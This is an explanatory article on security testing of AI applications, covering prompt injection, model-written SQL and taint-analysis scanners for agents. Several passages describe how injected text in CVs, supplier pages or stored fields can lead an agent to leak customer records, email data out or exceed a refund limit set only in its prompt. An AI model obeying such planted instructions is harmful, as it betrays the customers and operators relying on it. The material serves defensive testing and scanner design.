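# Static and dynamic security testing of AI applications

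## AI applications, their weaknesses and the two kinds of test

An AI application is software that sends inputs to a language model, a program trained to continue text, and uses the output. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that screen job applicants. Besides the model, an application can include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), data that it looks up, functions that it runs when the model's output calls for them (tools), and the ordinary code and settings that connect these parts.

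Testers check the security of AI applications in two ways. Static scanning examines the code, configuration, prompts or model files without running the application. Dynamic testing sends inputs to the running application and observes what it does. Simulating an attacker against an AI application, by hand or automatically, is usually called AI red teaming.

### The path of a request

Most AI applications handle a request in roughly the same way. In the general workflow that *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) describes, a user sends a request, and the application wraps it in a prepared prompt and passes that to the model. The model returns an action or a piece of code, which an execution component runs, often against a database or a network. The application then tidies the result and shows it to the user.

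In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) traced these steps in a job-site chatbot they built with LangChain, a library that handles the traffic between an application and a model. When a user asks for, say, the five best-paid jobs in London, LangChain puts the question at the end of a long prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as a database expert, lists the tables and columns, and lays out the fields to fill in: question, SQL query, result, answer. (SQL is the language programs use to query databases.) The model continues the text by writing a query. LangChain stops it there, because otherwise the model would invent the result too. LangChain then extracts the query, runs it on the database, adds the returned rows to the prompt, and sends the expanded prompt back to the model. This time the model writes the answer, and the user sees a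 list of five jobs.

In this account, the model only writes text, and ordinary code acts on that text, so the model never accesses the database directly. By the second call, the developer's instructions, the user's question and the database rows are all in one string.

LangChain also had a variant that could run several queries before answering. That is a step towards an agent, an AI application in which the model chooses which tools to call and in what order. The developer may write the tools or connect outside ones through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools and data sources.

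### How an attacker's text reaches the database

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, distinguishes direct from indirect injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. An injection is direct when the user's own input changes the model's behaviour, and indirect when the text arrives in data that the application reads from somewhere else. In the standard example of indirect injection, a job candidate with no access to a recruiter's CV-scoring system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

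The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack on programs that paste a visitor's input directly into a database query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change the query. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping the visitor's value separate from the query, so the database engine never interprets the value as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Training and filtering can make an injection less likely to work, but he doubts that anything will rule it out.

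That matters more when code runs what the model writes, as in the job-site chatbot. Developers learn early to distrust input from a visitor's browser, but they may not think to check the model's reply, because it comes from a service they chose, in the format they asked for, and so looks like the application's own data. Its content still depends on everything in the prompt, including the attacker's part. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, compares the pattern to second-order SQL injection, in which the dangerous input does not come straight from the attacker. Similarly, if an application passes model output to a system shell, the program that runs operating-system commands, the attacker may end up running commands on the server. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* therefore advises developers to treat the model "as any other user" and to validate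 what it sends to backend functions.

Pedro and colleagues attacked the chatbot on their own job site, whose database connection could run any statement on any table. They repeated each attack 30 times against GPT-3.5. With LangChain's standard prompt, an attacker needed no SQL, because the model turned plain English requests to dump or alter other people's records into working queries. The researchers then added restrictions on reading and writing to the prompt, but their attacks bypassed each in all 30 attempts. In the indirect version, the attacker planted text in a database record, and the attack took effect when another user asked the chatbot a question.

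GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so those success rates are out of date. Newer evidence suggests that how an application is built around the model matters whichever model it uses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a web application with a tool-calling model and tried to make it send web requests of the attacker's choosing from inside the server. They ran five scenarios on seven models and found large differences in how often the attack worked. They conclude that the model usually gives the attacker a way to reach an existing weakness rather than creating a new one, and that how often this happens depends on the model.

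This is compatible with David C's pessimism. He is writing about the path into the model, where no complete fix exists, while Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian are writing about the path out of it, where decades of ordinary security practice apply. However, a parameterised query protects only values inserted into a query that the developer wrote. When the model writes the entire query, the developer has to rely on other restrictions, such as limits on what the database account may do.

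It is harder to say how often these problems occur in practice. For its latest Top 10 list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) checked its experts' ranking of risks against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection came first for the third year running, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams defending hard against it, so that fewer clean cases reach the public record. That may be right, but a low count cannot confirm it. Classification may also play a part. MITRE notes that many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection look like familiar injection flaws with a model in the middle, so two people could classify the same incident differently. Expert opinion and the incident record agreed better on excessive agency,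 meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs, which rose from sixth place to third.

### The order-support assistant

The running example is an invented order-support assistant for an online shop, and it has excessive agency. Customers write to it about late or damaged orders. The model can call four tools. One runs any SQL the model writes against the shop's order database, and the others fetch supplier web pages, send email and issue refunds. The model chooses which tools to call and in what sequence, so the assistant is an agent.

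The assistant's developer took two shortcuts. The assistant uses a single database account that can read and write every customer's rows. The refund limit of $100 per order appears only in the system prompt, and the refund tool's code pays whatever amount the model puts in the call.

This works well in normal use. Suppose a customer asks why a kettle has not arrived. The application combines the system prompt, a description of the database tables and the customer's message into one prompt. The model writes a query for that customer's order, and the application runs it and adds the resulting row to the prompt. The model then requests the supplier's page, which gives a new delivery date. It calls the refund tool to refund the $6 delivery charge and the email tool to send a confirmation, then writes a reply.

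An attacker has several ways in:

- A customer can write a message that steers the model towards a query over other customers' rows. The database account permits the query.
- Someone who controls a supplier's page can plant text there that leads the model to email order data to an outside address. The customer whose question set this off has done nothing wrong and may notice nothing.
- A customer can leave text in a stored field, such as a delivery note, which the model reads weeks later while it serves somebody else.
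- Any of these people can aim at the refund tool. The $100 limit is a sentence in the same prompt as the attacker's text, and OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* is blunt about such limits: controls that exist only in a system prompt "are not enforced against injection".

David C suggests estimating the damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Here, the attacker could reach every customer's records, the shop's email and its money.

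### Static and dynamic testing in ordinary software

Static scanning of ordinary code is called static application security testing, or SAST. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), a comparison of detection techniques on a Java web application of about four million lines, defines it as automatic tools scanning source code for patterns that indicate vulnerabilities. The simplest pattern is a call to a function known to be risky.

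Taint analysis traces whether untrusted data from an entry point (the source) can reach a dangerous operation (the sink). In a web shop, the source might be the search box and the sink a database query. The tool follows the search term from variable to variable and reports a path if nothing on the way makes the data safe. A guard is a check or restriction between source and sink, such as validation, an allowlist of accepted values, or a permission.

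A finding is a reported weakness together with its evidence. For SAST the evidence is a place in the code, and OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools* lists the file name and line number among the method's main benefits for developers. SAST also scales, so a team can run it every night or on every change. The team can also make it a release gate, an automatic check that can stop a code change or a release. OWASP also lists serious weaknesses of SAST. The tools produce many false alarms, have trouble with authentication and access control, and often miss configuration problems because the configuration is not in the code. It can also be hard to prove that a finding is a real vulnerability.

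Dynamic application security testing (DAST) tools generate attacks and run them against a live program without access to its source code. According to *DAST*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry agrees on this basic definition but disagrees about which tools it covers. Some people reserve the term for web application scanners, while others include fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs.

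A dynamic test needs an oracle, which is the rule, program or judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. In ordinary software the oracle is often simple. For example, if the tester logs in as one customer and the server returns another customer's invoice, the attack worked, and the response proves it. The test does not show which line of code is faulty, and it does not cover pages that the tool never reached. Once a developer has fixed the weakness, the team can keep the attack as a regression test and rerun it after each change to check whether the weakness has returned.

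The 2022 comparison also covered two manual techniques. In one, an analyst writes and runs planned test cases, and in the other, the analyst improvises from experience. AI red teaming draws on both automatic and manual testing.

### What a language model changes

Developers specify part of an AI application's behaviour in natural language, such as the order-support assistant's $100 refund limit. A tool that parses Python can find the sentence stating that limit, but only as a string. The rules of Python do not determine how the sentence affects a refund call, or whether the assistant will keep to the limit when a customer argues.

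Much of an AI application's behavior is not determined until someone uses it. A SAST tool that checks for SQL injection looks for code that inserts a user's input into a query. In an assistant whose model writes the SQL, the code contains no queries, only a line that passes the model's text to the database. Whether a scanner reports that line depends on whether it treats a model call as a source of untrusted data. The model also chooses which tools to use, so the code does not fix the order of operations. The assistant might fetch a web page before sending an email in one run but not in another.

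An AI application's output can also vary between runs. Pedro and colleagues set their model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0, the lowest value, and its output still differed slightly from run to run. One of their indirect attacks succeeded every time on the single-query chatbot but only 60% of the time on the multi-query one. An ordinary DAST result is usually a yes or a no, but the more natural measure for an AI application is the attack success rate, the share of repeated attempts in which an attack achieves its aim. One failed attempt establishes very little, so OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to repeat their runs and to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. The results from Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian show that the model version matters because changing the model can change how easily an attack succeeds, perhaps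 by a lot, even when the code stays the same.

The oracle is also harder to build. If an injected instruction makes the assistant email a customer list to a stranger, its reply in the chat window may still look normal. Testers have to watch the outgoing mail and the database, and for some outputs they need a person or a second model to judge whether harm occurred.

### Precision and recall

A test's precision is the share of its findings that are real, and its recall is the share of real weaknesses that it finds. Suppose the order-support assistant has 10 real weaknesses. A static scanner reports 12 findings, of which 6 are real. A red team reports 4 findings, all real, including 2 that the scanner also reported.

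| Test | Findings | Real ones | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | 12 | 6 | 6/12 = 50% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Red team | 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 100% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Both together | 14 | 8 | 8/14 = 57% | 8/10 = 80% |

The figures are made up, but they illustrate a real trade-off between precision and recall. A scanner that flagged every line of code would have perfect recall, but it would raise so many false alarms that nobody would read its output. If a red team reported only the vulnerabilities it had demonstrated twice, its precision would be excellent, but it might miss most of the vulnerabilities in the application.

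Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can check the findings. Measuring recall requires the total number of weaknesses, which nobody knows for a live application, so researchers test scanners against weaknesses that are already public. He et al. assembled 35 known vulnerabilities in AI applications, and their scanner found 27, a recall of 77.1%. Such tests are a fair way to compare tools on the same set, but they are weaker evidence of how well a tool will work on a new application, whose flaws may not resemble those already found.

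## Static scanning of code: following data to and from the model

The most dangerous thing the order-support assistant does is run SQL that a model wrote. Taint analysis is designed to find this sort of flaw, but a standard taint analysis of the assistant would probably report nothing, because the path from the attacker to the database runs through the model, which contains no code for the scanner to follow. Researchers have recently proposed several ways to deal with this problem, most of which raise some false alarms or miss some weaknesses.

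### Taint analysis step by step

Here is a simplified version of the assistant's code, cut down to the database tool:

```python
1  def answer(message):
2      prompt = SYSTEM_PROMPT + TABLES + message
3      call = model.complete(prompt)
4      query = call.arguments["query"]
5      rows = run_sql(query)
6      return model.complete(prompt + str(rows)).text
7
8  def run_sql(query):
9      return db.execute(query)
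```

On line 3 the model receives the customer's message and asks for the database tool. Line 4 takes the SQL out of that request, and line 9 runs it. A taint analysis goes through this code in four steps:

1. List the sources, sinks and guards. Here the obvious source is `message` and the sink is `db.execute`. The code has no guards.
2. Build a data-flow graph. The scanner draws a link from each place that sets a value to each place that uses it, so `message` leads to `prompt` on line 2. Where one function calls another, it links the argument to the parameter, so `query` on line 5 leads to `query` on line 8.
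3. Search the graph for a path from a source to a sink. TaintP2X, the scanner by He and colleagues, works from both ends. It collects the functions that tainted data can reach, collects the functions that lead to a sink, and looks for complete paths through the functions in both sets.
4. Report each path that no guard interrupts, with the file and line numbers.

Suppose `message` is the only source. The scanner follows it into `prompt` and then into the model call on line 3, but no further. When a scanner lacks the code of a library function, it relies on a data-flow summary, a short statement of which inputs affect the output. Model calls come with no such summary. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established scanners, treat a model's reply as opaque and never mark it as a source. The scanner would therefore find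 no path to `db.execute` and would not flag the assistant.

One fix is a rule that treats the model's reply as tainted whenever the prompt is tainted. The scanner can then follow data from the customer's message through the model, but attackers can also write on a supplier's page or in a delivery note. The developer would have to list every web page, stored field and tool result as a source, and the scanner would miss attacks through any source the developer forgot.

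He and colleagues mark the model's output itself as a source. The path now starts on line 3, passes through `query` on lines 4, 5 and 8, and ends at `db.execute` on line 9, with no guard on the way. This holds whether the attacker's text came from the customer, the supplier or an old delivery note, because all three pass through the model call.

A scanner would need to determine what a guard on this path blocks. For example, a check that every query starts with `SELECT` would block simple attempts to change the data, but a customer could still read other customers' orders. A scanner that accepted any check as a guard would miss this weakness, and one that ignored all checks would keep reporting paths that developers had already made safe.

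### TaintP2X: a scanner built around model output

He et al. built TaintP2X on Pysa, an open-source static analysis framework. Of TaintP2X's 97 sources, 49 are interfaces from model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 48 come from libraries such as LangChain that sit between the application and the provider. It also has 236 sinks, including functions that run code or commands, query databases, open files or make network requests.

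A fixed list cannot cover the functions that developers write themselves. A team might wrap its model calls in a function called `ask_assistant`, and the names OpenAI and LangChain would then not appear in the rest of the code. TaintP2X finds each listed call, extracts the function or class around it, and asks a language model (DeepSeek-V3) whether that code also returns model output. If it does, TaintP2X treats the wrapper as a source.

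After the taint search, a language model prunes the results in two ways. It drops a path if the prompt contains only fixed text, because an attacker cannot influence such a prompt. It also reads the functions along each path to judge whether any check makes the data safe.

AnyNode, a component for the image-generation program ComfyUI, shows why someone has to judge whether a check is adequate. It passes Python code written by a model through a class named `CodeSanitizer`, which rejects code that uses any function on a forbidden list, and then runs the code. The list was incomplete, and He and colleagues used a function missing from it to write a file to the host machine. A scanner that went by the class's name alone would have counted it as a guard.

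He and colleagues then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 open-source repositories with different parts switched on:

| Configuration | Real findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint propagation alone | 79 | 139 | 36% |
| With wrapper detection | 95 | 168 | 36% |
| With wrapper detection and path checking | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| Full system, which also checks the prompt | 78 | 36 | 68% |

Wrapper detection found 16 more real weaknesses without lowering precision. Path checking removed 121 of the 168 false findings. The prompt check removed 11 more false findings but also 7 real ones, so it is not worth using if missing a real weakness is worse than having a reviewer spend a few minutes on a false finding.

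The paper's figures for missed weaknesses are inconsistent. It reports four false negatives for the full system, but the number of real findings fell from 95 to 78, which suggests that pruning lost 17. Both figures cover only the 263 candidates that the taint search proposed. Recall calculated from this table would be too high because it would leave out any weakness the search never proposed. TaintP2X's recall on known vulnerabilities is a better guide.

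The 36 remaining false findings had three main causes. Some functions only looked like model calls. Some sinks were harmless in the way the developer had used them, such as a call that starts a program without a shell. In others, a check that operates only at run time blocked the path. TaintP2X handles only Python, and it has trouble with code that an application loads or generates while running, which He and colleagues say is common in AI applications.

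Letting a language model dismiss findings is risky, because each wrong dismissal hides a real weakness. He and colleagues had three security experts audit 100 paths, and the experts' judgments agreed well with the model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from ordinary software, based on 200 scanner warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. When language models decided which warnings to drop, every model tested dropped some confirmed bugs. When the model only set up the surrounding code and a conventional program analysis made the decision, the process removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and lost no confirmed bugs.

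The same division of labour may be harder to apply to AI applications. A program analysis can sometimes prove that a kernel error cannot occur, but whether a filter on model-written code is strict enough often depends on what the developer intended, which may not be recorded in the code.

### How taint crosses a model call

Treating every reply as tainted is cautious but can cause false alarms, because part of a prompt often has no effect on the reply. Suppose the assistant's prompt also contains the customer's preferred language, copied from a profile page. If the model writes the same SQL whatever the language, an attacker who controls only that field may be unable to reach the database.

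Xu, Cheng and colleagues try to work out which parts of a prompt matter. Their model, PRISM, starts from the placeholders in a prompt, meaning the slots that a program fills in when it runs. They collected 8,119 pairs of a placeholder and a model output, using prompts from real open-source programs, and sorted them by how much of the placeholder's content survived:

- The model copies the content word for word, such as an order number.
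- It rewrites the content but keeps the meaning.
- It compresses the content, for example into a summary.
- It reduces the content to a signal, such as a yes or no on a refund.
- It leaves no trace of the content.

They also recorded the form of the output, which could be ordinary language, structured data such as JSON, or something executable such as code or SQL. The form matters because a program can run a command in a tool call but usually just displays a sentence describing the same command. Combining the two dimensions and adding patterns from real examples produced 25 labels.

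Four of the labels mean that the content did not reach the output because the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability to use it, or refused. PRISM treats a placeholder with only these labels as blocked, and one with any other label as reachable. The output is tainted if at least one reachable placeholder is tainted.

To test this, the researchers took 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous operation from 62 Python files. Human reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the placeholder could influence the operation in 110 of the pairs. Reporting all 353 pairs gives a recall of 100% but a precision of only 31%. PRISM reached a precision of 72.5% and a recall of 93.6%. Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 81.7%, against 47.5% for reporting everything. Language models given the code, the prompt and the output, but not the labels,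 scored between 50.0% and 62.8%.

The labels probably account for only part of this gain. Only 30 of the 353 pairs had the "ignored" label, and the other blocking labels were rarer, so the labels alone could have cleared at most a few dozen of the 243 harmless pairs. PRISM also uses a language model to check whether the output reaches the dangerous operation in the code, which the report-everything baseline does not do. Much of the benefit seems to come from splitting one hard question into two easier ones. It would be useful to compare PRISM with a scanner that taints every model output and then traces the code carefully.

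Using the labels for security is also a problem because PRISM gets them from sample outputs, which the researchers generated by filling each placeholder with a plausible value. An attacker could instead put an instruction in the language field, and a model that ignores the field when it contains "French" may not ignore the instruction.

The labels also depend on the model. In a separate test, the researchers tried to reproduce prompt-injection vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six still worked, and the models' safety training had stopped the others. PRISM flagged all six vulnerable versions and did not flag any of the six patched ones. However, a path that one model blocks could become exploitable again when the developer changes models.

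*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that uses the model's internals instead. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves between positions in the text only through attention. Each attention head, one of many small units in the model, gives every earlier position a weight. If a head gives position *s* the weight *a* when computing its result for position *t*, a small change at *s* can change that result by at most *a* × *c* times as much, where *c* depends on the head's parameters and the text. If the weight is zero, the change has no effect on the result. The researchers proved this for whole networks and had a computer check the proofs.

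A model can attend heavily to a placeholder without using it, and a placeholder that gets little attention can still determine the output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, with a threshold set to miss about 1% of true flows. In tests on programs from 2,103 groups of related repositories, 12% to 14% of placeholders did not reach the output. At the 1% setting, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of these false flows, depending on the model.

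Sightline needs a recorded call, including the prompt and reply, so a scanner cannot use it on source code alone. It is better suited to monitoring an application or analysing its logs. The 1% figure also holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker has reason to make them different. Still, Xu and colleagues tested Sightline in an agent with rules against acting on untrusted data, and it removed about half of the unnecessary taint without letting an attack through.

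Taint analysis can also track which user a piece of data belongs to. *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps via Automated User-Scoped Taint Analysis* (Sen and Liu, 2026) describes a calendar application that stores each model reply under the text of the question. If user A asks about today's first event and user B then asks the same question, B gets A's answer. This leak involves no attack, and a search for untrusted input reaching a dangerous function would miss it.

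Their tool, Access Flow Guard, tags each input with its user, assumes that every model output carries the tags of its inputs, and reports any place where two users' data can meet. It is an early prototype, and the demonstration is not entirely convincing because the two users' connections in the sample code go to different ports. That would normally mean separate stores, so the reported leak might be a false alarm. The idea would still suit the order-support assistant, whose worst failure is to give one customer another customer's rows.

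### When the model chooses the tools

In the listing above, the code always runs the database tool. The full assistant has four tools, and its code is more like "run whichever tool the model named". No line of code passes a supplier's page to the email tool, but the model can fetch the page and then write an email based on it.

A cautious scanner has to assume that any tool's result can influence any tool's arguments. Counting a tool's influence on its own later calls, that makes 16 possible flows with 4 tools and 900 with 30, most of which will be harmless. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACaM* that a simple stand-in for the model, which turns tainted input into tainted output, both breaks legitimate flows and misses real problems.

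ACaM represents an agent as a graph. Its nodes are the model, the tools, the code that coordinates them, and the channels through which data moves, such as files, network requests and shared variables. In one example, a tool that fetches news stores its access token in a shared variable, and a tool that saves a user's preferences sends everything in that variable to a remote server. Each tool looks harmless alone, but together they can leak the token. ACaM finds the link by recording which tools write to the variable and which read from it.

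ACaM also uses a language model, but only for judgements that cannot be made from the code alone, and the model's answers cannot override facts from the static analysis. For example, the scanner labels each channel public, internal or secret, and the model can raise the secrecy level but not lower it. If ACaM cannot analyse a piece of code, it marks the result as unknown rather than safe.

Santra and colleagues planted multi-tool leaks in real agents and measured how well different methods could reconstruct them. ACaM scored 0.980, the best method using only a language model scored 0.903, and methods using only static analysis scored at most 0.342. The researchers chose which leaks to plant, so ACaM may do worse on leaks that occur naturally. It also found real problems in unmodified agents, and the team built working exploits for ten of them. Several of these exploits relied on ordinary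 software flaws and needed no decision by the model.

### Why a dangerous operation is not yet a vulnerability

AI agents contain many dangerous operations because people want them to run commands and send emails. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three tools that run the same system command. In the first, the agent's input goes straight into the command. In the second, the code replaces the input with a fixed value before the command runs, so the agent has no influence. In the third, the input must pass an allowlist before it reaches the command. A scanner that searched only for the command would report all three alike.

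Cui's scanner, AgentSecGraph, starts at each dangerous operation and works backwards through the code to see whether an outside value can influence the operation. Along the way, it notes possible guards, such as allowlists, login checks or restricted file paths. Cui separates this evidence from a claim of vulnerability, which also depends on who can reach the application, what permissions the application has and whether the guards work.

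In 67 open-source agent repositories, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 candidate operations. It found evidence that an outside value could influence 9,821 of them (41%), and evidence of a possible guard for 3,075 of them (13%).

The other 59% are not necessarily safe, because AgentSecGraph mostly follows data within a small area of code and can miss a connection that runs through several functions. The scanner found a possible outside influence for 84% of operations that write files but only 8% of the 1,304 database operations. Agents probably influence their databases more often than that, and a plausible reason the scanner misses it is that database calls often sit further from the code that receives the input. This is a serious weakness when scanning an application like the order-support assistant.

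Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours in 13 repositories, either by running them in a controlled setting or by replacing the dangerous step with a harmless substitute. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities under the tested conditions. This is good evidence that a reachable dangerous operation can be harmless. The proportion of 20 out of 22 may not hold for candidates in general, because Cui did not choose the cases at random and used a panel of language models to help decide which candidates to examine first.

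A scanner may miss a real vulnerability in the order-support assistant's refund tool, where the $100 limit is only in the system prompt and the refund code has no guard. A general list of sinks is unlikely to include a shop's own refund function, so the team would have to add it. If the developer then put the limit in the refund code, the scanner would find the same path with a guard on it, and a person could check that the guard rejects a $101 refund.

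### Language models that review pull requests

Some newer scanners give most of this work to a language model. They usually run on a pull request, a proposed change to a program that other developers review before it is merged. Schneider's *Building a Security Scanner for LLM Apps* describes one from Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications. The scanner's AI agents read the change and search the rest of the repository to see how the new code fits in. It then comments on the lines it flags as dangerous, explains the problem and suggests a fix.

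OpenAI now owns Promptfoo. OpenAI (2026) announced the acquisition on March 9, 2026, before the deal closed. Promptfoo has since described itself on GitHub as part of OpenAI and said that its software remains open source.

Schneider's explanation of why the scanner needs so much tracing is useful beyond this one product. An ordinary scanner looking for SQL injection can flag every unsanitised string that enters a query and need not trace its source. Some warnings will concern strings that no attacker could influence, but the developer can easily resolve them by using parameterised queries everywhere.

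The shortcut fails for AI applications because there is often no easy fix once the model writes the whole query. A scanner that flagged all unsanitised model output reaching a database, a shell or an email function would flag what many agents are built to do, which Schneider compares to telling developers to secure their AI applications by not building any.

Taint propagation alone had 36% precision in the TaintP2X experiment, and reporting everything had 31% precision in the PRISM experiment. At that precision, developers would have to dismiss about two false warnings for each real one. *QASecClaw* (2026), a study of false alarms in ordinary scanners, notes that developers gradually lose trust in a tool when many of its alerts are wrong. They may then ignore the correct warnings too.

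Promptfoo's scanner therefore checks where the model's input comes from, where its output goes, and what the model is allowed to do. Schneider's main warning sign is a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The order-support assistant has all three, in its database, its supplier pages and its email tool. Untrusted content plus a powerful action, such as a refund, can be dangerous even without private data.

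By default, Promptfoo's scanner did not report a feature in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, that ran model-written SQL without validation, because many teams rely on the database's own permissions. The order-support assistant has the same design, but its database account has no such limits. Whether the scanner would flag it may depend on whether the account's permissions appear in the repository.

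Schneider tested the scanner on code changes that had introduced publicly known vulnerabilities. It caught one in Vanna.AI, which ran model-written Python, and one in LangChain's JavaScript version, which ran model-written database queries. These examples don't establish a detection rate, and because the vulnerabilities were already public, they may have been in the underlying model's training data. Schneider also reports that the scanner found problems in Promptfoo's own code that every other reviewer had missed. This is encouraging, but it reveals little about how many problems the scanner misses.

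Datadog, a software monitoring company, has a similar scanner. Green and Shah explain in *Detect vulnerabilities in LLM applications with Datadog's AI-native SAST* that a language model follows data through the code and a separate step verifies each candidate finding. For prompt injection, the scanner treats the model call as the sink. In their example, a web program adds text from a visitor's request directly to a prompt, and the scanner flags the path.

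Line 2 of the order-support assistant does the same with the customer's message, and so does almost any chatbot. Green and Shah say the scanner looks for paths without appropriate handling or validation, but it is unclear what counts as appropriate. If David C is right that nothing reliably separates instructions from data inside a prompt, a developer cannot fully fix such a finding at the point where the text enters the prompt. The finding is more useful as a reminder to check what the model can do next.

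How well such a reviewer works also depends on its model. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested agents built on the open-weight models Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 as code scanners. All three reported harmless code as vulnerable, and their accuracy was very low. These models are far behind the best current ones, so the result is evidence against cheap substitutes, not against the method. A team that switches its reviewer to a smaller model to save money should measure false alarms and misses again on code with known weaknesses.

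## Static scanning of configuration, prompts, tool descriptions and model files

Two of the order-support assistant's worst weaknesses are outside its program code. The database account's permissions are in the deployment settings, and the $100 refund limit is a sentence in the system prompt. Taint analysis can trace a customer's message to the database without detecting either weakness.

Other AI applications have more material to scan. Models use tool descriptions to select which tools to call. Some agents load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, from public collections. Some applications open model files that can run code as they load. Scanners can examine all of these without running the application, but each type needs its own rules.

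### MCP and deployment settings

An agent usually reaches an MCP server, a program that offers tools to models, through an entry in a settings file. The entry can specify the command that starts the server, the folders it may open and the environment variables it receives. Without changing the agent's code, a developer can give a file-reading server access to the whole disk instead of one project folder, and an attacker who steers the model may then be able to read everything on it.

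Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe an open-source scanner for agents, which divides a project's files among four smaller scanners:

- The Python scanner traces data within each function, from parameters, web requests and model replies to dangerous calls. It also reports code that joins user input to a system prompt.
- The secret scanner searches for passwords and keys.
- The MCP scanner reads nine kinds of settings file as structured data. Its rules look for overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources, exposed secrets, and missing sandboxes or authentication.
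- The privilege scanner searches code and shell scripts for excessive system rights, such as administrator commands that need no password.

Agent Audit then removes duplicates and gives each finding a confidence score.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. They compared it with Semgrep and with Bandit, a scanner for common Python security mistakes:

| Scanner | Found | Missed | False alarms | Reported recall |
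|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 | 95.2% |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 | 29.7% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 | 23.8% |

Bandit's row adds up to 37 vulnerabilities, not 42. On all 42, its recall would be 26.2%.

The comparison favours Agent Audit because Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark. Ten of the benchmark's vulnerabilities are in MCP settings, which Bandit and Semgrep do not interpret, and 12 are exposed credentials, of which Semgrep found one. If those two groups do not overlap, Semgrep found 9 of the other 20. This is good evidence that general code scanners miss agent settings, but weaker evidence of how many vulnerabilities Agent Audit would find in other projects.

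All six false alarms came from MCP rules that flagged safe settings. Rules about settings are prone to this because a scanner can detect that a server is allowed to open a large folder, but not whether the server needs that access. Both misses were in a sample written in TypeScript and Markdown, which are outside the tool's main scope.

### The assistant's settings and system prompt

Here are three invented extracts from the order-support assistant's project:

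```text
settings.yaml
  database_url: postgres://assistant:${DB_PASSWORD}@orders-db/shop

setup.sql
  GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO assistant;

system_prompt.txt
  Never refund more than $100 on one order.
```

The settings file names the database account, but the account's permissions are in `setup.sql`. In many projects, they exist only in the live database. The privilege rules that Zhang and colleagues list don't cover database permissions, so the team would have to write its own. A simple rule would find each account that a model-controlled tool uses, look up its `GRANT` lines, and report the account if it can change data or read every table.

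This rule would flag the assistant's account. It would raise a false alarm if the database also had row-level policies that limited the account to one customer's orders. It would miss the problem if an administrator had widened the permissions by hand and never updated `setup.sql`. Reading the permissions from the live database would catch such changes, but the scanner would then need access to production.

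The refund limit is harder to check. Agent Audit, like Datadog's scanner, would probably flag the line of code that joins the customer's message to the prompt, but that warning does not mention refunds. A better rule for this case would search the prompt for limits, such as sentences with "never", "at most" or a sum of money, and check whether the tool's code enforces each one.

A keyword search would find the $100 sentence, along with harmless ones such as "never use slang". A person or a language model would then have to read the refund function. If the function pays whatever amount it receives, the finding is real. A maximum of 100 in the tool's published parameter list would not be enough unless the code also rejects larger amounts, because the model could still send one.

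### Credentials

Agent Audit's secret scanner uses more than 40 text patterns to find common kinds of key, database address and login token, then uses Shannon entropy to discard placeholders. The entropy of a string is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each distinct character's share of the string. A string of identical characters has an entropy of 0, while a 32-character key in which each of the 16 hexadecimal digits appears twice has an entropy of 4 bits per character.

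Entropy separates random keys from obvious placeholders, but it works poorly on passwords people invent. The placeholder `changeme` has an entropy of 2.75 and the plausible real password `Summer2026` has 2.92, so a threshold of 3 would discard both. A file's checksum is harmless but looks as random as a key. The scanner assigns lower confidence to matches in test and example files, which cuts false alarms but can hide a real key that a developer pasted into a test.

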